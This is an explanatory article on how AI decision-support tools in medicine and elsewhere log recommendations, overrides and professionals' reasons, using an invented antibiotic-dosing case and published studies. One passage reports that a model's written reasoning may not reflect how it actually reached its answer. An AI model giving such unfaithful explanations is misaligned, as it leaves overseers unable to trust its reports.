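# Audit trails, override paths and decision records in AI decision-support tools

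## What happens when a professional acts on an AI recommendation

A decision-support tool is software that recommends an action or judgement to the person making the decision. Doctors use such tools to choose drugs and doses, caseworkers to judge which families are at risk, and recruiters to shortlist applicants. The professional may depart from the advice and remains responsible either way. Other people may later need to know what the tool recommended, who saw it, what that person did and why. Whether they can find out depends on what the software stored at the time and on the tool's override path, which is the steps, permissions and effort needed to disagree. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where hospital software has recorded doctors' responses to drug warnings for more than two decades.

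### An invented case

In this invented case, a hospital patient is receiving a full dose of an antibiotic that the kidneys clear from the blood. This morning's kidney test result is double the previous one, and an AI tool in the hospital's record system recommends halving the dose. Because the two earlier results were normal, the doctor suspects that the sample carried the wrong patient's label, so she keeps the full dose and orders a repeat test.

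Either choice could do harm. If the result is real, the drug may build up in the patient's body; if it belongs to somebody else, half a dose may leave the infection undertreated. Her suspicion is reasonable, since a Croatian laboratory guideline, *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, lists a sample from the wrong patient among the causes of a sudden change between two results, along with a real change in the patient's condition. But mix-ups are rare. *Evaluation of 18 quality indicators from the external quality assurance preanalytical programme* reports that they affected 0.009% of requests, about one in 11,000, in the median Spanish laboratory. A mix-up must be more likely when a result doesn't fit two earlier ones, though nobody on the ward could say by how much.

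### From the chart to the outcome

The tool starts from whatever the record system sends it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. AI Consult runs whenever a clinician fills in and leaves a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. It sends the notes made so far to a language model, which returns a severity colour, a rationale and an action to consider.

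The antibiotic tool would likewise read the new kidney result, the current dose and perhaps the earlier results. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, distinguish a clinician who has information that the system lacks from one who has the same information and disagrees. If the tool read only the latest result, the doctor had information it lacked, and the developer should supply it with more data. If it read all three, any fault lies in how it weighed them. Nobody can tell which without a copy of what the tool read, and an ordinary hospital system may not keep one. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* describes the work of reconstructing this kind of information afterwards. To work out which messages were in a doctor's inbox when an alert arrived, the researchers went back a year, collected every message since, and then used status data to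 remove those already dealt with.

Next, the tool may or may not display its advice. AI Consult shows a green tick, a yellow bell that clinicians can choose to open, or a red pop-up that they must acknowledge before they continue. For clinicians outside the trial group, Penda ran it in "shadow mode", in which the software called the model and logged the replies but displayed nothing. A database of recommendations can therefore hold thousands that no clinician saw. Exposure means that the software showed a recommendation to a particular person, but it does not prove that the person read it.

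The user then accepts, modifies, rejects, defers or ignores the recommendation. Hospital systems store more about this step than about any other. Chen, Cutrona and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, studied two rule-based alerts about smoking in Epic, a commercial hospital record system. For each alert, they could extract an identifier, the times when it fired and when someone responded, the trigger, the action taken, the override reason and any order signed from it. These entries can mislead, though. Staff pressed the button that acknowledged the screening as complete in 55% of the encounters where the screening alert fired, but the screening answers were in the record in only 32%.

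Penda's managers had trouble telling why clinicians had not acted on an alert. They tracked the share of visits "left in red", in which the model's last reply was still red. Korom and colleagues point out that a high share could mean that clinicians had not seen the alerts, had not read them, or had read them and decided otherwise.

The action and its outcome come last. The repeat test appears in the system as a new order, and its result arrives some hours later. Keeping the full dose requires no new order, so the central action in the case may leave no entry. Singh and colleagues propose a record that links the patient's state, the recommendation, the response, the action, the clinician, the payment arrangement and an outcome measured weeks or months afterwards. Outcomes need careful interpretation. If the repeat test confirmed the doubling, the doctor would have been wrong about the label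 but not necessarily wrong to check.

### Log, audit trail and decision record

A log is an automatic record of technical events, which organisations keep mainly for engineers and investigators. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* reproduces real rows from Epic, each with a worker's identifier, a patient's identifier, an action and a time. A typical action is "CHART REVIEW MEDICATIONS TAB SELECTED". In that style, the doctor's morning might come out as follows (the entries are invented, like the case):

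| Time | User | Patient | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:41 | System | 1 | Kidney result filed |
| 08:43 | System | 1 | Dose recommendation displayed |
| 08:44 | Doctor A | 1 | Recommendation acknowledged |
| 08:46 | Doctor A | 1 | Laboratory order signed |

These four lines don't link the laboratory order to the recommendation or contain any reference to a label. A doctor who dismissed a warning unread and then ordered a routine blood test would leave the same four lines. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* gathers the limitations reported in published studies. Among the most common are that the logs miss anything that happens outside the record system and that researchers need other methods to learn why people acted as they did.

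An audit trail is a time-ordered set of records that lets someone reconstruct a decision. Hospital writers often use the two terms interchangeably, as Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues (2025) do in *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*. But one of the definitions that the US standards agency NIST collects under *audit trail* requires the record to be sufficient to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events from beginning to result. The four lines don't meet that requirement. A trail for the antibiotic case would also need the version of the tool, the text on the doctor's screen, her reason, the laboratory's handling of both samples and the repeat result. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that even a trail establishes only the order of events, not that one caused another.

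A decision record is the entry for one decision. It covers what the tool recommended, who saw the recommendation, what they did and why. The doctor's could be short: "Tool advised half dose after kidney result doubled. Full dose kept. Two earlier results normal, suspect mislabelled sample, repeat sent." With her name and the time, that is enough for most readers. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for clinical AI agents, keeps this content separate from the technical envelope, which shows that an entry is authentic and in the right order. The separation is useful because an authentic log entry can still be useless to an auditor.

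An override is a deliberate decision not to follow a tool's recommendation. The doctor's decision was an override. A colleague who closed the same message without reading it and left the dose unchanged would not have made one, although many hospital statistics would count both as overrides.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes people acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system fails to flag. In the antibiotic case, a professional with this bias would halve the dose without looking at the earlier results. If the tool had missed a real doubling, they would assume there was no problem because they had received no warning.

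AI recommendations can strongly affect a professional's judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the study measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a working tool misleads them.

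### Who needs the record

A doctor who overrides an AI tool's warning needs her reason on record as a defence. Tewfik and colleagues warn that an override leaves an electronic footprint that can support a malpractice claim if the patient comes to harm. A bare log records only the warning and its dismissal, so without her reason nothing in it would suggest that she had exercised judgement.

The colleague on the next shift needs less information, but needs it sooner. The note should say that the full dose is intentional, that a repeat test is pending, and that someone must review the dose when the result arrives. Without that note, the colleague may see the same recommendation and accept it. This is a realistic worry. The interruptive smoking alerts that Chen and colleagues studied reappeared ten minutes after a user postponed them, or when someone reopened the chart.

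The patient wants to know what happened and whether anyone has since altered the record of it. Tewfik and colleagues describe *Vargas v. Lee*, in which a patient who needed an amputation after foot surgery asked for the audit trail of his records. The hospital objected, but the court ordered it to hand over the trail. In *Miller v. Sauberman*, a judge also ordered the defendant to produce an audit trail, even though the defendant estimated that doing so would cost $250,000.

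The hospital wants to find faults in the tool, the laboratory and its own procedures, and the developer wants a better product. According to *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), a stepwise record would let reviewers retrace a missed diagnosis as they do at a morbidity and mortality conference, a hospital's internal review of cases that went badly. The paper's evaluation used past cases, so how clinicians would use the record is still unknown. Singh and colleagues, who developed their proposal at the company Altitude, treat overrides as training data because in each one an expert has compared two actions and preferred one.

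These interests conflict over the reason the doctor records. The colleague and the developer want to read "I think someone mixed up the tubes", but that note may look bad in court if the repeat test confirms the first result. She therefore has a motive to write less, or to write with a lawyer in mind. The hospital also has conflicting interests, because a patient's lawyer will ask for the same audit trail that the hospital would want for its own review.

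Records of disagreement can also be used to assess staff. Penda showed each clinician in the trial group their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers' rates. Together with coaching, this lowered the rate substantially. Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, but the same measure would count against the antibiotic doctor, at least until the repeat result came back. Singh and colleagues would go further and use the pattern of overrides to estimate each clinician's skill in each clinical area. Their concern is a serious one, because a system that learned naively from overrides might stop recommending a good treatment when many clinicians lack the confidence to start it. But every disagreement would then affect the estimate of the doctor's competence.

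Responsibility is also in dispute. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* reports an American Medical Association proposal that developers, hospitals and clinicians share it. Sharing responsibility is difficult when the record contains only the doctor's click.

### Where the practice comes from

Audit trails, override paths and decision records in AI tools draw on three older practices. Hospitals that moved prescribing onto computers added automatic drug warnings and began to study how doctors responded to them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 such studies, the oldest with data from late 2000, and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Lenders that score applicants have long counted the loans that their staff grant below the cut-off or refuse above it, which they also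 call overrides. Regulated industries contributed the rules about records. The US regulation for food and drug companies, *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, requires time-stamped audit trails and forbids changes that obscure earlier entries.

If a tool uses a fixed rule, an investigator can look up the rule and work out what the doctor must have seen. This is harder with learned models and language models. For a language model, the investigator needs the model version, prompt template and settings in force that day. Ojewale and colleagues observe that organisations often have these scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads.

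Running a model again on the same record may not reproduce its advice. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, ran an open-weight model ten times on each patient's unchanged record and got highly consistent output for only 14.2% of patients. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, had AI agents place the orders themselves. They ran one model in groups of five identical runs, at a setting that allows varied output. In all 43 groups that placed any order, the orders differed between runs, and in 28 of them the differences involved a coded value, a dose or the substance to be tested. The models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, and stronger models may well be more consistent. Still, the only safe way to know what the doctor read is to store the text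 when it is displayed.

It is also harder to record a professional's response to advice written in prose. Suppose the tool had written "consider halving the dose and rechecking kidney function". The doctor kept the dose and rechecked kidney function, so she followed only the second part of the advice. A system that offers only "accept" and "override" can't record that decision accurately.

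## What makes an audit trail visible to its users

A hospital can keep a complete audit trail that nobody on the ward ever reads. A trail is visible to a user only if it passes four tests:

1. The right person can find it within the task, without opening another system or requesting an extract.
2. That person can understand it without an engineer.
3. They can add to it or correct it.
4. They can use it in the next decision.

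The answers depend on the user. An investigator may have no trouble using a trail that a doctor on a night shift can't open. The table below applies the tests to three things the hospital could offer the colleague who takes over the antibiotic patient: a complete backend log kept on the software's servers, a screen that shows only the model's explanation of its advice, and the doctor's own decision record, displayed beside the dose on the drug chart.

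| Test | Complete backend log | Model's explanation only | Doctor's record beside the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find it within the task | No: ward staff can't open it | Yes, while the message is on screen | Yes: it appears with the drug chart |
| Understand it | No: it consists of event names and identifiers | Usually | Yes: it is a few plain sentences |
| Add to it or correct it | No | No | Yes: the colleague can add the repeat result |
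| Use it in the next decision | Rarely: someone must first extract and interpret it | Partly: it gives the tool's reasons but not the doctor's | Yes: it says what to wait for and when to review the dose |

The explanation screen passes the first two tests but could still do the most harm. Suppose it reads "kidney function has fallen sharply, so the drug will build up at this dose". The colleague sees a good argument for halving the dose and no sign that the doctor doubted the result. The doctor's record prevents this only if it is where the colleague will see it before acting. If the doctor types the same sentences into a long progress note and the recommendation reappears on the drug chart, the colleague may halve the dose before reaching the note.

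The third test is compatible with the rule that nobody should alter a record, provided that each correction is a new entry. If the repeat test confirms the first result, the colleague adds an entry saying the label was right, and the doctor's suspicion stays readable above it.

### What system logs miss

More logging would not make the backend log visible to users. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) finds that the traces AI agents leave mainly help developers reproduce failures and evaluators score tasks. A trace may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or who can retract the message. Several of the systems in the paper had detailed technical traces but no equivalent record for the person whose work or account the agent had changed.

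*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* applies a similar argument to people working with AI tools. Article 12 of the European Union's AI law requires high-risk systems to support automatic logs, and current logs typically hold inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that many serious failures come from somewhere else: unclear roles, poor delegation, oversight that nobody exercised, or misunderstandings that nobody repaired. Its proposed minimum schema therefore adds six kinds of entry (the examples are invented):

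- **Changes of authority**, as when a doctor passes a dosing decision to a pharmacist.
- **The system's declared role and its observed role.** A recruitment tool may officially rank applicants, but it works as a filter if the recruiter opens only the top twenty applications.
- **Oversight checkpoints**, where a person should check the tool's work.
- **Repair episodes**, in which the person and the tool clear up a misunderstanding.
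- **Grounding signals.** In research on conversation, these are signs that both sides understand the same thing.
- **Final ownership of the decision.**

Two other papers show why such entries matter. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a log that shows only that an action took place can't establish whether a human was able to intervene. An investigator would also need to know whether that person had the authority and enough time to stop it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) warns against reducing an interaction to a final label such as "verified". Such a label omits what the person inspected, corrected or took back from the tool.

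The interaction-trace paper illustrates its schema with a synthetic hiring workflow and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about a chatbot that misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. These examples can show what the extra entries would contain, but not whether software would reliably recognise a misunderstanding or a change of authority, or whether busy staff would record one by hand.

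### SpotMe and the record of silence

Some of what happens between a person and a tool never appears on the screen. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) describes SpotMe, a research prototype whose audit panel also covers some of these moments. SpotMe is a browser extension that helps people explore a public dashboard about fatal police use of force in the United States. Every 15 seconds, it sends a language model the last 30 seconds of screenshots, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity. The model then decides whether to stay silent, ask if the user wants help, or help directly.

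Each entry in the panel lists what SpotMe detected from the screen, voice and mouse, how it interpreted the situation, and what help it considered. It also gives the trade-off between acting and staying silent, and the reason for the choice. In the paper's example, a user says that 70% of the incidents involved Black people while the chart shows 35%. SpotMe corrects him, and the entry cites the chart label, the spoken figure and the cursor's position near that part of the chart.

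When the model stays silent, the panel's entry shows whether it found nothing to help with or found something but held back. The model holds back when the evidence is weak, the benefit is small, an interruption would be too disruptive, or the user has switched off that type of help. The panel leaves out repeated entries when the situation hasn't changed.

Khan and colleagues based the design on sessions with 14 people, in which a researcher secretly played the assistant. They then tested SpotMe with 16 others, for about 90 minutes each. Some participants at first took its silence for a delay or assumed it was waiting for a question. After reading the panel, they understood that the silence was a decision. All 16 agreed, at 5 or more on a seven-point scale, that seeing these entries helped them understand how SpotMe worked.

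A doctor who receives no warning about a dose also can't tell whether the tool checked the dose and found nothing wrong, held back a weak warning, or never ran. The green tick in Penda's AI Consult shows that the tool ran, but a blank screen leaves all three possibilities open. Recording when the tool gave no warning therefore gives some protection against automation bias.

Of the four tests, SpotMe does best on understanding. Fifteen of the 16 participants found its information easy to make sense of, although five wondered how it drew conclusions about them from what it sensed. One asked how it could know she was confused. SpotMe does worse on the third test, because participants could dispute an entry but not correct it. One wanted to tell SpotMe not to stay silent next time. Another objected when his earlier comment seemed to affect a later decision. Khan and colleagues conclude that judging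 an entry and changing the system's future behaviour should be separate steps.

There was some evidence that the panel informed later decisions. One participant switched SpotMe from helping directly to asking first, partly because she could review afterwards what it had held back. A moderator introduced the panel to everyone, so it is unknown whether people would find it unprompted. A visible trail can also change the behaviour it records. Once participants knew what SpotMe sensed, two of them changed how they clicked or asked questions to help it interpret them.

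### A trail for auditors

Ojewale and colleagues designed their language-model audit trail for another reader, an auditor who needs to know, perhaps months later, which model was running and who approved it. Its three layers are called capture, store and use.

In the capture layer, small pieces of code record events during training, deployment and operation. Staff record their decisions in the same trail, including approvals and waivers of the usual controls, each with an owner, a reason and a scope.

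The store layer adds each event to the end of the trail with a hash, a short value computed from the entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits an old entry, its stored hash no longer matches, and an auditor who recomputes the chain will detect the change. Someone who controlled the whole file could hide an edit by recomputing that entry's hash and all the later ones, so a serious system would also need the digital signatures or outside timestamps that the paper suggests.

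The use layer lets auditors check the chain, reconstruct a timeline, compare two versions and export an extract.

Ojewale and colleagues demonstrated the design with a small open-source library and two invented cases, but they didn't test it on auditors or clinicians. In one case, an assistant that drafts clinic notes may have contributed to missed follow-up care. The trail would show the safety team which version and templates were in use at the time and who approved the wider rollout, but the team would still have to review the patients' charts.

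Little of this would help the colleague on the ward, except for any limits on the tool's approved use. If the hospital had approved the dosing tool only for patients with stable kidney function, that limit would belong in the auditor's trail, but the doctor and her colleague would also need to see it next to the recommendation.

### Showing what colleagues did

The colleague in the antibiotic case learns from one earlier decision about the same patient. In *Expanding Explainability* (2021), Ehsan, Liao and colleagues proposed letting users learn from other people's past cases as well. With this approach, which they call social transparency, a tool shows its users who did what with earlier recommendations, when and why. They drew these four elements from workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) points out that the approach needs no change to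 the model and works even when nobody can see inside it.

Ehsan and colleagues explored the idea in interviews with 29 people. Eight were salespeople, and most of the others worked in cybersecurity or healthcare. Each played a seller who had to quote a client a price for software. They saw an AI recommendation of $100 with the factors behind it, named a price and rated their confidence. The interviewer then showed them how many teammates had sold at the recommended price, and then entries from three colleagues. Each entry gave the colleague's name, photograph and job title, the date, the decision, the outcome and a comment. One came from a director who had sold below cost to keep a customer.

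After reading the entries, 26 of the 29 participants lowered their price, and the mean price fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Mean confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10. Participants ranked colleagues' actions and reasons well above who the colleagues were and when they acted. Several valued the entries for information the model lacked, such as the effects of the pandemic. One said she now had less confidence in the AI and more in herself.

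Ehsan and colleagues suggest that the entries made people more cautious about price. The interviews can't establish whether the new prices were better, because the client was fictional and there was no comparison group. The prices also became much more alike, with their standard deviation falling from $57.20 to $15.80. Participants all read the same three entries, so their prices could have converged because the entries were informative or because participants copied from them.

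Later experiments on similar designs have been less encouraging. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three randomised experiments in which a total of 1,280 online workers received advice from an AI while judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the first, some workers always saw another worker's opinion as well. They took longer and followed wrong AI advice less often, but they also rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. The second experiment gave similar results even when the researchers attributed the extra opinion to another AI.

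In the third experiment, workers could request a second opinion. Those who requested at least one relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more of the correct advice, but only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI.

In another randomised experiment, Alsobay (2024, *The Effect of Social Information on Reliance and Efficacy in AI-assisted Prediction*) tested the effects of conversations with peers and summaries of peers' decisions. On average, neither directly affected trust in the algorithm, and Alsobay detected no effect on how effectively people used its advice.

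This evidence is inconclusive for hospitals. The workers in Lu's study saw only a stranger's verdict on the same film review, whereas social transparency shows a colleague's reasons and the outcome of an earlier case. Reasons and outcomes may well have a different effect from a verdict alone, but the evidence for showing them still comes mostly from interviews about a hypothetical sale.

### Clutter, copying, confidentiality and misleading explanations

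Anything added to a screen takes attention from the task. When Ehsan and colleagues piloted their sales page, they found that showing everything at once was too cluttered, so they revealed it in five steps, with an interviewer explaining each. Ward staff don't have time for that. The usual remedy is to show one line and keep the rest a click away. Lu's third experiment gives this some support, because the option to request an opinion didn't lengthen decisions. But people who are wrongly sure of themselves have little reason to click, so the visible line should include whatever a colleague mustn't miss.

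Mistakes can also spread when users see their colleagues' decisions. One of Ehsan's participants felt that the director's discount gave them permission to do the same. Another, who worked in cybersecurity, said that knowing someone else had made a similar choice "distributes the risk". That may help a nervous analyst reject bad advice from a machine, but it can also replace the analyst's own judgement. A human resources manager thought groupthink would be especially serious in hiring.

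Designers could ask users for their own view before showing them anyone else's, and include decisions that turned out badly. They could also remove names and job titles, although this may help less than they hope. In Lu's second experiment, only the content of the opinion mattered, whatever its stated source. That result may not apply to colleagues, because strangers on a website have no seniority over each other. The antibiotic doctor's record has a better safeguard, because she wrote down which test will show whether she was right.

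Confidentiality is harder to protect, because a useful entry often contains details about a patient, a client or a colleague's performance. In Ehsan's study, most salespeople were happy to see names and photographs, but many participants from healthcare and government services had concerns. Removing names helps less on a small ward, where everyone knows who was working that morning. One participant wanted SpotMe to ignore any personal conversation with her husband if he walked into the room, but she could only switch the microphone channel on or off. The main response to these problems is to limit who can see each part of the trail.

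The final objection concerns explanations that don't show what produced the output. In *Visible Reasoning*, Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026) cite a finding by Turpin and colleagues that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, and they call such reasoning "a status update, not auditable evidence". SpotMe's panel is open to the same objection because it shows a justification for each decision, not a trace of the model's internal reasoning.

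Anbalagan and colleagues built a separate program that ranks the sources a model consulted, largely by how closely each source's text resembles the answer. In one demonstration, an AI career adviser used five sources about a fictional student. Resemblance had a weight of 0.8 and directness a weight of 0.2. The student's social media profile scored 0.68 for resemblance and 1.00 for directness, giving it a total of 0.74, the highest of the five. When a user excluded the profile and ran the adviser again, its recommendation changed from policy analyst to data scientist.

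The ranking alone is weak evidence because, as the paper acknowledges, a source can resemble an answer without having influenced it. In an investment example, all four sources scored between 0.66 and 0.70. Such small differences are weak support for the paper's conclusion that company and economic data, and not news, drove the advice.

Users learn more by excluding a source. In all three demonstrations, removing the top-ranked source changed the answer more than removing the bottom-ranked one. However, the data were made up, and the researchers don't describe rerunning the tool with every source kept, which would have shown how much the answers vary on their own. Of 50 students and AI professionals, 46 said the panel helped them understand and trust the recommendation, but nobody measured whether it helped them catch errors.

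The antibiotic doctor could use the same feature to exclude the new kidney result and run the tool several times without it. If the tool then consistently recommended the full dose, she would know that its advice depended on the result she doubted.

### Who should see which layer

*When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that rich logs can expose workers' actions and private records to developers and auditors who don't need them. It calls for access by role, limits on purpose and retention, and a way to extract the minimum evidence for a dispute. In the antibiotic case, a hospital could divide the trail as follows:

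| Layer | Contents | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Note in the task | Full dose intentional, repeat test pending, when to review | Everyone treating the patient, by default |
| Full decision record | The advice as displayed, the doctor's reason, later corrections | The same staff on request; the patient and case reviewers |
| Patterns across decisions | Counts of responses, without names | Managers, safety staff and the developer |
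| Technical log and approvals | Events, model versions, settings, who approved the tool | Engineers, auditors and investigators |

Some people will need access beyond these limits. A developer investigating a fault may need the kidney results that the tool read, but not the patient's name. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that logs hold redacted summaries and point to fuller records under stricter control. Organisations could also exchange signed references, which let an outside auditor check that a record exists and is intact without reading it.

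One of Ehsan's participants thought that each team should decide how much the rest of the organisation can see. This may suit a sales team, but a hospital can't leave the choice entirely to the ward, because patients, investigators and courts also have claims on the record.

Managers' access is the most delicate case, because they could also use the entries to assess staff. Ojewale and colleagues want access to the trail to be auditable as well. If the doctor could see who had opened her entries, she would at least know whether her manager was reading them.

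## What a decision record must contain

The doctor's note about the antibiotic gives the next shift enough to act on, but someone investigating the case six months later will also need to know what the tool had read, whether its advice reached her screen, and whether the patient received the dose she chose to keep. A decision record therefore needs about a dozen fields to cover who saw the advice, what they did and why, and some of those fields describe the tool rather than the user.

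### Who saw it

A decision record must first identify the user and their role. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 drug alerts in an academic emergency department. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, overrode 64% of their alerts, fellows 61% and faculty 56%. Residents also received nine-tenths of the alerts, so the department's overall override rate is close to theirs. If the overall rate rose and the records had no role field, a manager couldn't tell whether doctors had changed their behaviour or more trainees were on the rota.

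The setting matters too. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts*, observers watched prescribers at an English hospital respond to 119 alerts. Prescribers overrode alerts about preventing blood clots more often during ward rounds than outside them, though the study was small and covered one specialty. On a ward round, a junior doctor may type while a consultant decides. The login identifies only the typist, so the record needs a second name when somebody else made the decision.

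The next fields concern what reached that person. People often merge five different facts here:

| Fact | Can software observe it? |
|---|---|
| The tool generated the advice | Yes, on the tool's own server |
| The advice appeared on the user's screen | Yes, but only the program that draws the screen can confirm it |
| The user opened it | Yes, if opening it takes a click |
| The user read it | No; time on screen and scrolling are weak evidence |
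| The user relied on it | No; a comparison of the user's answers before and after the advice gives an estimate |

Even a request for advice doesn't prove that the user saw it. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants who wanted a recommendation had to enter a code within a time limit. Those who failed never saw the recommendation, but a log of requests would have counted them as having received it.

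Ordinary hospital logs can show fairly well whether someone opened an alert, but hardly whether they read it. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* examined 799 rule-based alerts that someone had opened in a doctor's electronic inbox, all about the drugs of older patients who had just left hospital. In 172 cases, the person who opened the alert wasn't the doctor it was meant for. For 616 of the others, the researchers could trace the doctor's next five minutes. In 208 of these, the doctor went straight to that patient's chart. The rest stayed on screen for a median of 15 seconds, which is long enough for a doctor to read a short warning and decide that it needs no action, but the doctor could also have spent that time on something else, such as answering the phone.

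By the end of the next day, doctors had done something in the patient's chart after another 330 of the alerts. But these patients had just come home from hospital, so their doctors had other reasons to open their charts.

The record must also preserve the screen, including its exact words, anything hidden behind a click and any other messages shown at the same time. Saving an image is the simplest way to do this, but the image will also capture any other information about the patient on display.

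### What they did

A user's response and the final action need separate fields because they often differ. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 rule-based drug alerts in a Seoul emergency department. Each alert appeared as a line of text before the doctor confirmed an order, and it didn't require a response. The log counted an alert as overridden if the order stayed the same. By that measure, doctors overrode 200 alerts and heeded 182.

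The researchers then read the patients' records and also counted an alert as overridden if a doctor had issued the same prescription again within 48 hours. This raised the number of overrides to 355, so at least 155 of the 182 alerts that had apparently worked ended in the same prescription anyway.

Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that doctors overrode frequently, so the 93% total isn't the department's general override rate. The 48-hour window is also a judgement call. A shorter window would miss some repeat orders, and a longer one would include more new prescriptions that doctors wrote because the patient's condition had changed. Still, if a system had stored only the first click, most of the successes it recorded would have been false.

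A useful record holds the user's response to the tool, the order as signed, and the state of that order at a fixed later time, with a flag if they disagree. Responses and later actions can also differ outside medicine. For example, a recruiter may accept a tool's shortlist and later interview someone who wasn't on it.

### Why they did it, and what the tool had to go on

The user's reason for rejecting the advice gets its own field, along with who wrote it and when. The reason may be a sentence or a code from a list. If the advice had several parts, the field should also identify the part the user rejected.

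For the tool, the record must contain the input values it read, when each was measured, and anything it looked for and didn't find. It must also contain the versions of the model, prompt template and settings, the tool's advice, and any uncertainty the tool stated. A number such as 0.8 needs a note on what it means. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* evaluated its system's confidence only as a ranking, checking that it tended to be higher for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones. The paper didn't establish that a score of 0.8 corresponds to being right 80% of the time, though a reader of the record might easily assume so.

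The last field links the decision to its outcome. It stays empty until someone adds the outcome as a new entry.

### The whole record for the antibiotic case

Creatinine is a waste product in the blood whose level rises when the kidneys fail to clear it. The case and all the values below are invented.

| Field | Entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Creatinine 160 µmol/L, filed 08:41; current dose 1,000 mg every 8 hours; earlier creatinine results not read | Tool |
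| Version | Dosing model 4.2, prompt template 17 | Tool |
| Advice | "Creatinine 160. Reduce dose to 500 mg every 8 hours." Generated 08:41 | Tool |
| Stated uncertainty | 0.86, displayed as "high confidence" | Tool |
| Person and role | Doctor A, ward doctor, deciding alone | Record system |
| Displayed | 08:43, as a pop-up with the full text; earlier results not on screen | Record system |
| Opened | No separate step | Record system |
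| Own judgement before the advice | Not collected | Record system |
| Response | Dose reduction rejected, 08:44 | Doctor A |
| Action taken | 1,000 mg every 8 hours continued; repeat creatinine ordered 08:46 | Record system |
| Difference between response and action | None | Record system |
| Reason | "Two earlier results normal, suspect mislabelled sample, repeat sent." Written 08:46 | Doctor A |
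| Outcome | Repeat creatinine 82 µmol/L, filed 11:20; full dose confirmed 11:32 | Laboratory and Doctor B |

Doctor A supplies only her response and one sentence. The software already has the rest, or could have it if the hospital asked for it before buying the tool.

The inputs show that the doctor had information the tool lacked, because the tool read only the latest result. A normal repeat supports her doubt about the first result, but it doesn't prove that someone mislabelled the tube, because the laboratory could have measured the right sample incorrectly. An investigator would need the laboratory's own records to tell which happened.

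### A first judgement before the advice

The empty field in that table limits what anyone can learn about the tool's influence. The doctor rejected the suggested dose, so the advice didn't change the dose. But nobody can tell whether the pop-up prompted her to order the repeat test or she would have noticed the odd result by herself, because nobody recorded what she intended to do at 08:42.

Agreement between users and a tool has the same defect. Suppose a tool advises on 100 cases and the final decision matches its advice in 90. If the users would have made the same choice without the tool in 85 of those 90 cases, the advice changed five decisions. If they would have done so in only 40, the advice changed 50, but the final decisions would look the same.

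Experiments solve this by asking for a person's answer before showing them the AI's. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants submit a choice and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, then see the AI's response and can keep or change their choice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the same order to calculate a "switch fraction", the share of cases in which people changed their first answer to match the AI's. In the example above, the switch fraction would be 5% or 50%. The paper also counts how often the final answer was correct when the person and the AI had disagreed at first, which helps show whether people switched when they should have.

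For numerical decisions such as doses, a common measure is the share of the distance that the user moved towards the advice:

(first answer − final answer) ÷ (first answer − advice)

A doctor who planned to give 1,000 mg, was advised to give 500 mg and settled on 750 mg has moved 250 mg, half the distance to the advised dose.

Recording a user's first answer can also reveal influence that leaves the decision unchanged. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, participants picked a diagnosis before an AI confirmed or contradicted it. The odds that they changed it were about 230 times higher after a contradiction than after a confirmation. They kept their diagnosis in 76.5% of trials, but their confidence still shifted in those trials, and the shifts after confirmation and contradiction differed by about one point on a seven-point scale. A record of only the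 final diagnoses would not show this influence.

Users may be wrong about whether the advice influenced them, so asking them afterwards is not enough. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) measures changes in decisions separately from people's opinions of the AI and from whether they recognised its influence, because opinions and reliance don't always match. The paper also cites evidence that people often discount advice that is far from their first judgement, although clinicians have moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it at first. The record must include the user's first judgement so that reviewers can tell how far the advice was from it.

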